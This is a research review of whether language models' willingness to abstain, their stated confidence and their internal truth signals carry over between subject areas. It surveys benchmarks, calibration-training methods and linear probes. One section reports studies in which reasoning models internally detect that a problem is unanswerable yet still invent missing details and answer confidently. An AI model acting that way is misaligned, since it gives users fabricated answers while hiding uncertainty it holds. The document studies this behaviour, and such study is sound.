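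Scoring is also a problem because the study graded TruthfulQA with a program that measures how similar an answer's wording is to reference answers, so a small change in wording can turn a pass into a fail. When the researchers asked 16 models selected questions again, the verdict changed on a median of 25% of TruthfulQA items, compared with 2.8% for Do-Not-Answer, which used a different kind of grader. Random changes largely cancel out over hundreds of questions, but they make a score from a few questions on one subject unreliable.

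### Does training for good conduct carry over?

Comparing models can't show whether training that improves a model's conduct in one situation also improves it elsewhere. Evidence from Anthropic is mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the test scores, but not the results of separate audits. But Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both can be true if the content of the training determines how widely it affects behaviour.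 A developer who trains a model to be honest about medicine therefore can't assume that it will be honest about law, and the difference is least likely to show up on a test that resembles the training examples.

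## Does a model that admits ignorance in one field admit it in others?

A model's willingness to admit ignorance carries over between fields to some extent. Some models answer more readily than others, and there is moderate evidence that this tendency persists from one test to another. But how often a model abstains also depends on why it should abstain, and some reasons are more common in some fields than in others. A model's stated confidence can also be reliable in one field and badly misleading in another. The researchers tested the models as their developers released them, without further training in when to abstain.

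### Reasons for abstaining

A model may need to abstain for several reasons:

- It doesn't know something that is on record, such as a little-known person's birthday.
- The question lacks information. A dog owner might ask how much of a drug to give at 5 mg per kilogram without mentioning the dog's weight.
- The question has a false premise, such as that an Indian state has a prime minister.
- Nobody knows the answer, as with what Shakespeare ate on his tenth birthday.

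Only the first reason depends on the model, because more training text could supply the birthday but not the dog's weight. AA-Omniscience measures how often a model hallucinates when it lacks knowledge, so a model with a low hallucination rate there may still make up the dog's weight.

Whether a model admits ignorance depends heavily on why the question can't be answered as asked. According to *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025), GPT-4.1 correctly handled 85% of questions with a false premise and 81% of those with an unclear intention, but only 28% of those that lacked necessary details. Patients often leave out symptoms or test results, so a model could abstain too rarely in medicine because of how patients ask rather than because of the subject.

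### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, as well as answerable ones. Seventeen of the datasets already existed, and the researchers made the other three by deleting the background from mathematics and science problems, leaving only the final question. The datasets include questions with unknown answers, false premises, missing details or unclear intentions, as well as questions of opinion and questions whose answers have changed since the model was trained.

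A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judges whether each response abstains. A response counts as an abstention if it admits ignorance, expresses uncertainty or points out what makes the question unanswerable, even if it also answers part of the question. The judge's decisions matched the human labels for 88% of a sample. The main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the tested model abstains. A model that always abstained would have perfect recall, so Kirichenko and colleagues also measured precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. Precision was generally high.

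Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions that leave out information about the patient. The two sets differ in subject and in the reason for abstaining, so the gap doesn't show that models are less willing to admit ignorance in medicine. No model did best on every dataset. For example, OpenAI's o1 did better than GPT-4o on some false-premise questions but worse overall.

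Average recall was nearly the same for Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. More accurate models weren't reliably better at abstaining either. They abstained more often on mathematics problems with missing details, but less often on questions whose answers had changed since training.

### Reasoning models that notice the problem and still answer

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from. Recall was 24% lower on average after the reasoning training, and it fell even in mathematics and science, where the training had improved accuracy. Letting one of the models reason for longer made it more accurate but no more likely to abstain, and on some datasets less likely. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training which rewards correct final answers encourages models to give definite answers. Kalai and colleagues make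 a similar argument about tests that reward guessing.

The same pattern appears in newer models with published weights. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. The ordinary versions did better on questions that called for abstention than on answerable ones, while the reasoning versions did worse, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing. People recognised unanswerable questions more reliably than any of the reasoning models, but their task was easier because they had seen examples and only had to choose between "answerable" and "not definitively answerable".

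Models that fail in this way may still detect the problem. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (August 2025), Liu, Liu and colleagues gave five reasoning models 1,000 unanswerable mathematics problems, for example ones missing a key number. When the models failed to abstain, they either invented the missing detail or repeated the same reasoning until they reached the length limit.

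The researchers then interrupted the failed attempts at various points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the circular attempts, the model replied at some point that it didn't know. It could also often explain what was wrong with the problem, though by asking for an explanation the researchers had revealed that something was wrong. Their probes of the models' internal activity are better evidence because they involve no such hint. By the end of the reasoning, the probes could distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems with over 80% accuracy in most of the models.

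Liu and colleagues also report abstention rates on a second, easier set of mathematics problems. The five models ranked in the same order on both sets, but their rates were 13 to 33 percentage points higher on the easier one. So within mathematics, results on one set could predict which models abstain more often on another, but not their abstention rates.

Larger models have the same weakness. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that leading open and commercial models abstained on only 19% to 41% of questions with missing information.

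### Current models on nonsense and Arctic science

No complete AbstentionBench results seem to exist for the leading models of late 2026, but smaller tests cover some recent ones. Arena, a site that compares AI models, reports results on BullshitBench v2, a set of 100 nonsensical questions written in the technical language of software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Models clearly rejected between 2% (GPT-4o mini) and 91% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three judges, which may have raised its score. With about 20 questions per field, a model's score in one field has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points, so the test can detect only large differences between fields.

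Results from Google's models suggest that a model can get better at abstaining when it doesn't know the answer without getting better at rejecting questions that make no sense. From Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience fell sharply, to 50%, but the share of nonsensical questions rejected also fell, from 48% to 37%. The drop in rejections could be due to chance, but there is no sign of an improvement.

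In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models on 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research. Each question had four answers and an option to abstain. The researchers asked every question in two versions, one that included the right answer and one that replaced it with a wrong one. The table shows results for five models. The shares of right and wrong answers are calculated from other published scores and may be off by a point.

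| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Abstained after removal of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 34% | 3% | 63% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 40% | 19% | 41% | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 19% | 36% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 38% | 6% | 10% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 58% | 42% | 0% | 2% |

Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as a mistake when the right answer is available. This penalizes a model too heavily for abstaining on questions it can't answer. ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63% of these questions but was right about nine times in ten when it answered.

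Removing the right answer from the options tests whether a model notices that none of those left is correct. A model that knew the answer should notice that it is missing and abstain. ChatGPT Astra had picked the right answer 34% of the time, but its abstention rate rose by only 11 percentage points when that answer was removed. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol had been right 58% of the time, and its rate rose by only 2 points. Frequent abstention therefore doesn't show that a model can tell when no option is correct.

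Claude Fable 5.1's hallucination rate was about 35% in the Arctic test when the right answer was available, compared with 69% on AA-Omniscience. Either the subject or the explicit option to abstain may have contributed to the difference. The quality of the Arctic questions is also uncertain, because models wrote and checked them without expert review.

### Does readiness to answer carry over?

*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. Moran and Whiting asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, and counted how often each model said yes. Models that said yes unusually often on one set of questions tended to do so on others, with a median correlation of about 0.5. But that figure comes from three sets of judgements on a mathematics benchmark and two on a general knowledge benchmark. Four of the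 ten pairs of sets therefore compare a benchmark with itself, which may exaggerate the correlation between subjects.

The models largely agreed about which factual questions were hard, and differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they said no. Moran and Whiting could learn little about any one model's particular strengths from this shared sense of difficulty. In most of their tests on individual models, the average judgement of all the models was a better predictor of whether a model would be right than that model's own judgement.

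### One cutoff, two fields

Numerical confidence should allow finer control than a yes or no. A hospital could accept only answers with confidence above 0.8 and send the rest to a doctor. Whether the same cutoff works in another field depends on calibration and on how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions in medicine and 100 in law, and states a confidence of either 0.9 or 0.6 for each answer. In both fields, it states 0.9 for 60% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Only its accuracy differs, with 75 right answers in medicine and 25 in law.

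| | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers at 0.9 | 45 | 15 |
| Wrong answers at 0.9 | 5 | 15 |
| Right answers at 0.6 | 30 | 10 |
| Wrong answers at 0.6 | 20 | 60 |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.44 |
| Errors among answers above the 0.8 cutoff | 10% | 50% |

The AUROC is the same because it compares right answers with wrong ones, regardless of how many there are of each. If a share *h* of right answers and a share *g* of wrong answers pass the cutoff, and *A* is the model's accuracy, then

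$$\text{error rate above the cutoff}=\frac{g(1-A)}{g(1-A)+hA}$$

With *h* = 0.6 and *g* = 0.2, the error rate rises from 10% to 50% as accuracy falls from 75% to 25%. A hospital group that set the cutoff on medical questions and then used it in its legal department would accept as many wrong legal answers as right ones. Raising the cutoff wouldn't help, because the model never states a confidence above 0.9.

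Good calibration alone isn't enough either. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that reports its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, so no confidence cutoff can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A tester therefore needs both measures in each field.

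### How calibration varies between sets of questions

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that larger models were well calibrated on many kinds of multiple-choice question when the format was right. The researchers mostly measured confidence by the probabilities a model assigned to possible answers, not by confidence stated in words. They also trained models to predict whether they would know an answer. These predictions partly carried over to new tasks but were poorly calibrated on them.

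In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to state their confidence on six sets of questions. The table gives accuracy followed by average stated confidence for four of the models.

| Model | Science trivia | True-or-false trivia | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% / 92% | 84% / 92% | 45% / 71% |
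| GPT-4o | 97% / 92% | 85% / 93% | 36% / 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98% / 95% | 85% / 99% | 97% / 98% |
| o3 | 98% / 83% | 86% / 83% | 97% / 82% |

Claude Sonnet 4's average stated confidence was the same on both kinds of trivia, so it was underconfident on one and overconfident on the other. OpenAI's o3 stayed close to 82% throughout.

These sets differ in format as well as subject, but another test by Michael and colleagues keeps the task the same and varies the difficulty. Models guessed the age at which an American would die and estimated the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years of the actual age. For a margin of one year, they were 34% confident on average, but the true probability was 10%. For a margin of 20 years, they were 81% confident, but the true probability was 92%. Confidence changed less than accuracy, so a model that is well calibrated in an easy field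 will tend to be overconfident in a harder one.

If models keep similar levels of confidence on easy and hard questions, the ranking of which models are best calibrated can reverse. Across the 11 models, average confidence on the two trivia sets has a rank correlation of 0.49, close to Moran and Whiting's figure for readiness to answer, but the rank correlation for expected calibration error (ECE) is −0.54. The model o3 had the lowest ECE on true-or-false trivia and the highest on science trivia, because its modest confidence suited only the true-or-false set, which was harder. With 11 models, neither correlation is firmly established.

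Other tests suggest that stated confidence is partly a general tendency of the model. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on identifying an author's age. Average confidence differed reliably between models, but for five of the six, answers given with higher confidence were no more likely to be right.

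### How well confidence ranks answers, by subject

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, measured the AUROC of stated confidence for 33 models on 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, with 250 in each group of subjects. The averages across models were:

| Subject group | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Applied and professional, such as law and medicine | 0.750 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 |
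| Social and moral | 0.697 |
| Humanities | 0.688 |
| Natural science | 0.662 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 |

Confidence was most informative on professional questions, although models got more of those wrong than questions in any other group. Cacioli suggests that a model may be better at detecting whether it has retrieved a fact than whether a chain of plausible steps has gone wrong, but didn't test this. The order of the middle groups could be due to chance.

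Differences between subjects within a single model are much less certain. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.89 on professional questions and 0.49, no better than guessing, in natural science. But when Cacioli randomly split the questions in half, a model's pattern of strong and weak subjects in one half had a median correlation of only 0.16 with its pattern in the other. The models typically made only about 20 errors per subject group, so one or two errors could noticeably change a score.

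A model's overall AUROC was far more stable, with a correlation of 0.87 between halves. In Cacioli's full results, AUROC on professional questions correlates at 0.57 with AUROC in natural science, excluding GPT-oss-120B, which often failed to state a confidence. Without the four Gemma 3 models, whose confidence was almost uninformative in every subject, the correlation falls to 0.33. The small number of errors lowers both figures, so the true relationship is probably stronger.

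Even this limited carry-over may depend on using the same kind of test each time. Twenty of the models had also taken a test in which they chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer after giving it. Their skill at keeping right answers and withdrawing wrong ones had a rank correlation of zero with the AUROC of their stated confidence on MMLU.

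## Does training a model to judge its confidence in one field work in others?

Training a model to judge its confidence in one field usually helps in others, though less than in the field it trained on. In most experiments, the model's confidence in new fields moved closer to its accuracy, and the model got somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But most models start out overconfident, so anything that lowers their confidence on all answers tends to improve calibration. Better calibration alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to judge its own answers.

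### Learning from repeated answers

A developer can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on selected examples, to state better confidences. Each example needs a question, an answer and the confidence the model should state. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, obtain that confidence from the model's own behaviour:

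1. They ask the model the same question ten times and note its most common answer.
2. They count how many of the ten answers agree with it.
3. They work out how often the most common answer is right among all training questions with the same level of agreement.
4. They train the model to give the most common answer and to state that share as its confidence, with a little random noise added.

If nine of ten answers to a question agree, but the most common answer is right for only 70% of questions with that much agreement, the model learns to state 70% confidence, not 90%. This conversion from agreement to accuracy matters because a model can repeat the same mistake ten times. After training, GPT-4.1-mini had an ECE of 0.04 on school mathematics with the conversion and 0.37 without it. The AUROC was about the same either way.

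Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B on a mixture of academic questions, school mathematics and trivia. On new questions of these kinds, GPT-4.1-mini's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42–0.75 to 0.04–0.08. They then tested the model in three new fields. They also tried training the model to pick which of two questions it is more likely to answer correctly. The table shows how good GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence was after each kind of training.

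| Measure and field | Before | Trained to state confidence | Trained to compare questions | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, medicine | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| ECE, law | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| ECE, common misconceptions | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| AUROC, medicine | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| AUROC, law | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| AUROC, common misconceptions | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |

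Training the model to state its confidence raised the AUROC by only 0.04 to 0.06 in the three new fields, compared with 0.24 in school mathematics, one of the training fields. Calibration improved in medicine and law but got worse on misconceptions, where the model had been best calibrated. A general drop in confidence would have this effect, since it helps where a model is very overconfident but can make it underconfident elsewhere. It can't fully explain the results, though, because lowering every confidence by the same amount leaves the AUROC unchanged.

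Training a model to express confidence in one way, either by stating it or by comparing questions, didn't make it better overall at the other. This is surprising, because a model that drew on a single internal sense of certainty should have improved at both. Training on both tasks gave GPT-4.1-mini its best results. It also improved Llama's stated confidence the most, but left Llama worse at comparing questions than training on comparisons alone did.

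### Rewarding accurate probabilities

The other main method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes highly rewarded responses more likely. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the confidence the model states makes no difference. A method known as RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards) uses this reward instead:

$$R=y-(y-p)^2$$

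Here *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *p* is the stated confidence. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

The average reward is highest when the model states the true probability. This holds for any true probability *q*, because the average is

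$$q(2p-p^2)-(1-q)p^2=q^2-(p-q)^2$$

and the last term is zero only when *p* equals *q*. A scoring method with this property is called a strictly proper scoring rule. The squaring is essential. If the reward subtracted the plain gap between *y* and *p*, the average would be *p*(2*q* − 1), and a model with a 70% chance of being right would do best by claiming 100%.

Without the correctness term *y*, the reward would be only the negative squared error, and a model could get a perfect score by giving answers that were certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. With *y* included, a model that states the true probability *q* that its answer is right receives an average reward of *q*², which increases as its answers become more likely to be right.

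Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same reward by letting the model abstain. They imagine users who each want an answer only if the model's confidence is above a threshold *t*, with thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and abstaining scores 2*t* − 1. Averaging over all users gives the formula above.

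Wu and colleagues had first tried the more direct method of stating the threshold in the prompt and penalising wrong answers accordingly. Kalai and colleagues had proposed the same remedy for tests that reward guessing. As a training method, it worked badly in preliminary experiments. The model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold, and too often when the threshold was zero.

### From mathematics to facts

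Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on mathematics alone, using the squared-error reward. On very hard mathematics problems, a smoothed version of ECE fell from 0.63 to 0.18 and the AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.90. On SimpleQA's short factual questions, the smoothed ECE fell from 0.82 to 0.46 and the AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70.

The model answered only about 6% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, both before and after training. Its ECE of 0.46 implies that its average stated confidence was still around 50%. Wu and colleagues describe its calibration error as on par with those of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was close to Gemini's 0.45, but Grok 4's was lower, at 0.31, and GPT-5's was 0.10. The small model had a higher AUROC than Grok 4 (0.66) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.56), but a lower one than GPT-5 (0.84).

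In *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026), the model states its confidence twice, once before it starts reasoning and once after it has answered. Before reasoning, it can only judge how hard the problem looks, so the reward compares the model's confidence with how often its attempts at that problem succeed. After answering, it can also judge its solution, so the reward compares this second confidence with whether that answer is right.

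The two models had 7 billion and 30 billion parameters and were trained on mathematics problems. Outside mathematics, they were tested on GPQA (very hard multiple-choice science questions), TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The table compares each model before and after this training, using the confidence it stated after answering.

| Test | 7B, ECE | 7B, AUROC | 30B, ECE | 30B, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
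| Mathematics | 0.208 → 0.028 | 0.644 → 0.806 | 0.137 → 0.022 | 0.609 → 0.797 |
| GPQA | 0.419 → 0.093 | 0.584 → 0.585 | 0.248 → 0.025 | 0.626 → 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 0.276 → 0.082 | 0.763 → 0.809 | 0.298 → 0.111 | 0.597 → 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | 0.720 → 0.296 | 0.592 → 0.669 | 0.887 → 0.399 | 0.583 → 0.673 |

Calibration improved greatly on every test, and the AUROC improved on all but one. On GPQA, the 7B model's ECE fell by more than three quarters, but the model became no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Lower confidence is enough to explain the drop in ECE. Luck may be one reason the AUROC didn't improve. The model got 38% of these four-option questions right, and if it guessed at random whenever it didn't know, about half of its right answers were lucky guesses that no measure of confidence could have identified.

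The AUROC of both models rose more on TriviaQA than on GPQA, even though science problems seem closer to mathematics than trivia does. These results don't fit the idea that training carries over best to similar fields.

Finlay and colleagues also trained the same models with a reward for right answers only. This worsened both models' calibration on all three tests outside mathematics. The 7B model's ECE on GPQA, for example, rose from 0.42 to 0.61. Leaving confidence out of the reward may therefore make a model more overconfident in fields the training didn't cover.

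### Training a model to abstain

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, train models to abstain instead of stating a confidence. A right answer is worth 1, abstaining is worth *c* and a wrong answer is worth 0, so answering pays only if the chance of being right is above *c*. Simply maximising the average of this reward can go badly wrong. With *c* = 0.4, a small Qwen model ended up abstaining on every training problem. A model that almost never attempts an answer has almost no successes to learn from, so it stays stuck. Their method, GracefulRL, maximises a different quantity for each problem:

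$$(1-c)\log P(\text{right})+c\log\big(1-P(\text{wrong})\big)$$

As the chance of a right answer approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so training keeps pushing the model to attempt the problem.

Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on mathematics. They followed each problem with an instruction on how cautious to be, ranging from always attempting an answer (*c* = 0) to being careful and avoiding guesses (*c* = 0.8). On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut the larger model's wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points, so the model had learned to recognise many of the problems it would get wrong.

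They then tested it on AbstentionBench, most of whose questions have nothing to do with mathematics. The score there was F1, which combines the benchmark's two measures of abstention, precision *P* and recall *R*:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The average F1 rose from 0.472 to 0.677 as *c* rose from 0.2 to 0.8. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a version of the model trained to follow instructions but not by this method, scored 0.590.

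This is weaker evidence than the AIME result, because F1 only lightly penalizes models that abstain too often. If half the questions called for abstention, a model that abstained on every question would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. Some of the increase may also come from the instruction to be careful, which Qwen3-4B-Instruct might have followed too. Arora and colleagues report only "hints of generalization".

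### Reading confidence from inside the model

Some researchers train a separate predictor to estimate from the model's internal activity whether its answer will be right, without changing the model's statements. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, tested this on five open models and nine datasets covering factual recall, logic and mathematics. Probes that read the activity after the model has answered predict correctness better than probes that read it beforehand. Kale therefore trained a predictor to estimate the after-answer probe's output from the activity before the answer.

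Within a field, the predictor was better calibrated than a probe trained directly on whether answers were right. With 500 training examples from other datasets in the same field, its average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.27, compared with 0.31 for the probe. Across fields, for example from factual recall to mathematics, the predictor had no consistent advantage. It beat the probe at only three of seven training sizes, and both had an ECE of about 0.6 at every size.

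An ECE of 0.6 is very poor. Kale balanced the datasets so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65%, so a predictor that always gave 50% would have had an ECE of at most 0.15. Even the ECE of 0.27 within a field is worse than that, although a constant 50% can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Asking the same models for their confidence before they answered gave an ECE of about 0.35 on average, so predictors trained on a different field were worse calibrated than the models' own statements.

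Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) had much better results with a method called CoCal, described in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*. While Qwen3-8B was learning mathematics by reinforcement learning, they recorded its internal activity on each attempt and whether the answer was right. They then trained a small separate network on this data and tested it on five sets of factual questions. Qwen3-8B answered 31% of these questions correctly.

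| Source of the confidence | ECE, factual questions | AUROC, factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the original model | 0.638 | 0.580 |
| Stated after RLCR training on mathematics | 0.354 | 0.666 |
| CoCal, best figures of two versions | 0.104 | 0.726 |

CoCal carried over to other fields and Kale's predictors didn't, although both read internal activity. This may be because CoCal reads the activity while the model is answering, when more information is available. CoCal also learned from repeated attempts at about 40,000 problems, while Kale's predictors had at most 500 examples.

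CoCal also benefited from varied training data, which covered every stage of the model's training, including early stages with many mistakes. When Ni and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the same number of answers, all from the finished model, its best figures on the factual questions were an ECE of 0.176 and an AUROC of 0.667. These are clearly worse than CoCal's results but far better than Kale's, so the amount of data or the timing of the reading probably matters more than variety.

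Steyvers and colleagues also found that varied training data helps. When they trained GPT-4.1-mini to compare questions from only one of their three datasets, it improved little or not at all on the other two, and sometimes got worse.

### How much is just lower confidence?

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, show how much calibration can improve without any better judgement of individual answers. They estimate a model's confidence in an answer, correct it, and then have a model reword the answer with phrases such as "probably" to match. The correction turns an average confidence *μ* into

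$$\mu'=\sigma\big(w\,\text{logit}(\mu)+b\big)$$

where *σ* converts any number into a probability, logit does the reverse, and *w* and *b* are two numbers learned from one dataset. If *w* is positive, the formula can raise, lower or stretch confidences but never change their order.

Yeh and colleagues tested confidence corrections learned from one dataset on others, which covered academic questions, questions about a passage, and common misconceptions. With the best of three ways of estimating confidence, a correction from another dataset reduced calibration error by 30% to 62% on average. Sometimes it worked better than one learned from the target dataset. They found that this happens when a model errs in the same direction on both datasets. If a model is overconfident in two fields, a skill can therefore seem to have carried over between them when the model's confidence estimates simply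 needed lowering in both.

A correction chosen on one kind of question can also worsen calibration on another. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tested temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores for the possible answers by a single number before converting them to probabilities. They chose that number on general questions and applied it to multiple-choice tests. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell for two models and rose for two. For a version of Llama 3.1, it rose from 0.178 to 0.251, whereas a number chosen on the same kind of multiple-choice questions lowered it to 0.022.

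Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to spread their probabilities more evenly while still doing well on the training questions. This lowered ECE on the multiple-choice tests for all four models, even though the part of the training that spread the probabilities never used the right answers. But it sometimes made the models much less accurate. Mistral 7B's ECE fell from 0.335 to 0.082, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 52%.

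The rises in AUROC are better evidence that models learn something about their own answers. Before training, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B mostly stated confidences of 85%, 90% or 95%, but using more of the scale doesn't seem to explain the rises. Steyvers and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini used 81 different values on trivia when they added noise to the training targets and 12 when they didn't, yet AUROC across the training fields was almost the same either way.

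One of Ni and colleagues' comparisons also rules out average confidence as an explanation. On SQuAD, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, the model was right 32% of the time. A version of CoCal had an average confidence of 35%, and the matching network trained only on the finished model had 34%. CoCal still had an ECE of 0.04 and an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.14 and 0.67 for the other network.

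### Choosing a method by its results in the training field

Several of these studies compare two methods trained on mathematics, so we can check whether the one that did better in mathematics also did better in other fields.

| Model and researchers | Method | ECE, mathematics | ECE, factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Wu and colleagues | Stated confidence | 0.177 | 0.459 |
| | Critic | 0.061 | 0.665 |
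| 7B model, Finlay and colleagues | CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.296 |
| | CALIBER with swapped targets | 0.024 | 0.529 |
| Qwen3-8B, Ni and colleagues | CoCal (version with the lower ECE on facts) | 0.103 | 0.104 |
| | RLCR | 0.105 | 0.354 |

The critic is a second network that learns to predict the reward during reinforcement learning. In mathematics, it was much better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, but on facts it was much worse. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets, comparing the earlier confidence with the individual answer and the later one with the success rate, the error barely changed in mathematics but nearly doubled on SimpleQA. CoCal and RLCR also performed almost the same in mathematics.

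Results in mathematics sometimes agreed with those in other fields. For Finlay and colleagues' 30B model, swapping the targets raised the error from 0.022 to 0.087 in mathematics and from 0.399 to 0.536 on SimpleQA. But a developer who compares methods only in the training field can easily choose the one that does worse elsewhere, so the comparison should include questions from the fields where people will use the model.

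## Does a truth signal inside the model carry over to new subjects?

A probe that detects false statements in one subject often works in another if the statements have the same form and come from the same source. It often fails when the task or the dataset changes as well. Most experiments change several of these at once, so they can't show which change caused a failure. The predictors that Kale and Ni and colleagues trained on internal activity are related to the linear probe, a simpler tool that researchers have tested across many more subjects.

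### How to build and test a probe

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every token by a list of numbers, called activations. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, with 4,096 numbers per token at each. Building and testing a probe takes four steps:

1. Run the model on a set of texts and record its activations at one layer and one token. Researchers often choose the last token because only its activations can reflect the whole text.
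2. Label each text +1 if it is true and −1 if it is false.
3. Fit a logistic regression, which gives each of the numbers a weight, so that true texts get high scores and false ones low scores.
4. Apply the same weights to another dataset, without refitting them, and calculate the AUROC.

The score of a text with activations *h* is *θ* · *h* + *b*, where *θ* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. The third step chooses them to minimise

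$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i(\theta\cdot h_i+b)}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term grows when a false text gets a high score or a true one gets a low score. The second term penalises large weights. Without it, a probe with thousands of weights, trained on only a few hundred texts, could fit chance patterns in the sample. The list *θ* is the truth direction.

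Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, recommend an even simpler way to find a direction, which is to subtract the average activations of the false texts from those of the true texts. Probes built this way carried over to other datasets about as well as those built by other methods.

The truth signal that probes find must come from what the model learned. When Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random numbers in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, the AUROC of their probes on statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58. The signal could still be something that merely accompanies truth in the training examples, which is why the fourth step matters.

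A probe's performance can depend heavily on which token it uses. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested a version of Mistral 7B on trivia questions. A probe had an AUROC of 0.71 at the last token of the response and 0.85 at the last token of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

### True statements and right answers

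Some probes classify a statement that the researcher supplies, such as "The city of Paris is in France," as true or false. The label for that statement depends only on the facts. Other probes classify the model's own answer to a question as right or wrong, so the label also depends on what the model wrote.

A probe for the model's own answers could do well by detecting hard questions rather than truth. Orgad and colleagues' results suggest that their probe partly does this. It already had an AUROC of 0.76 at the end of the trivia question, before Mistral had written any of its answer. If two subjects are hard for different reasons, such a probe trained on one may fail on the other, even if the model represents true statements the same way in both.

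### Early results on supplied statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained a small neural network on the activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth. Its accuracy averaged 71% with OPT-6.7B and 83% with Llama 2 7B, where guessing would give 50%. With Llama 2, accuracy ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities.

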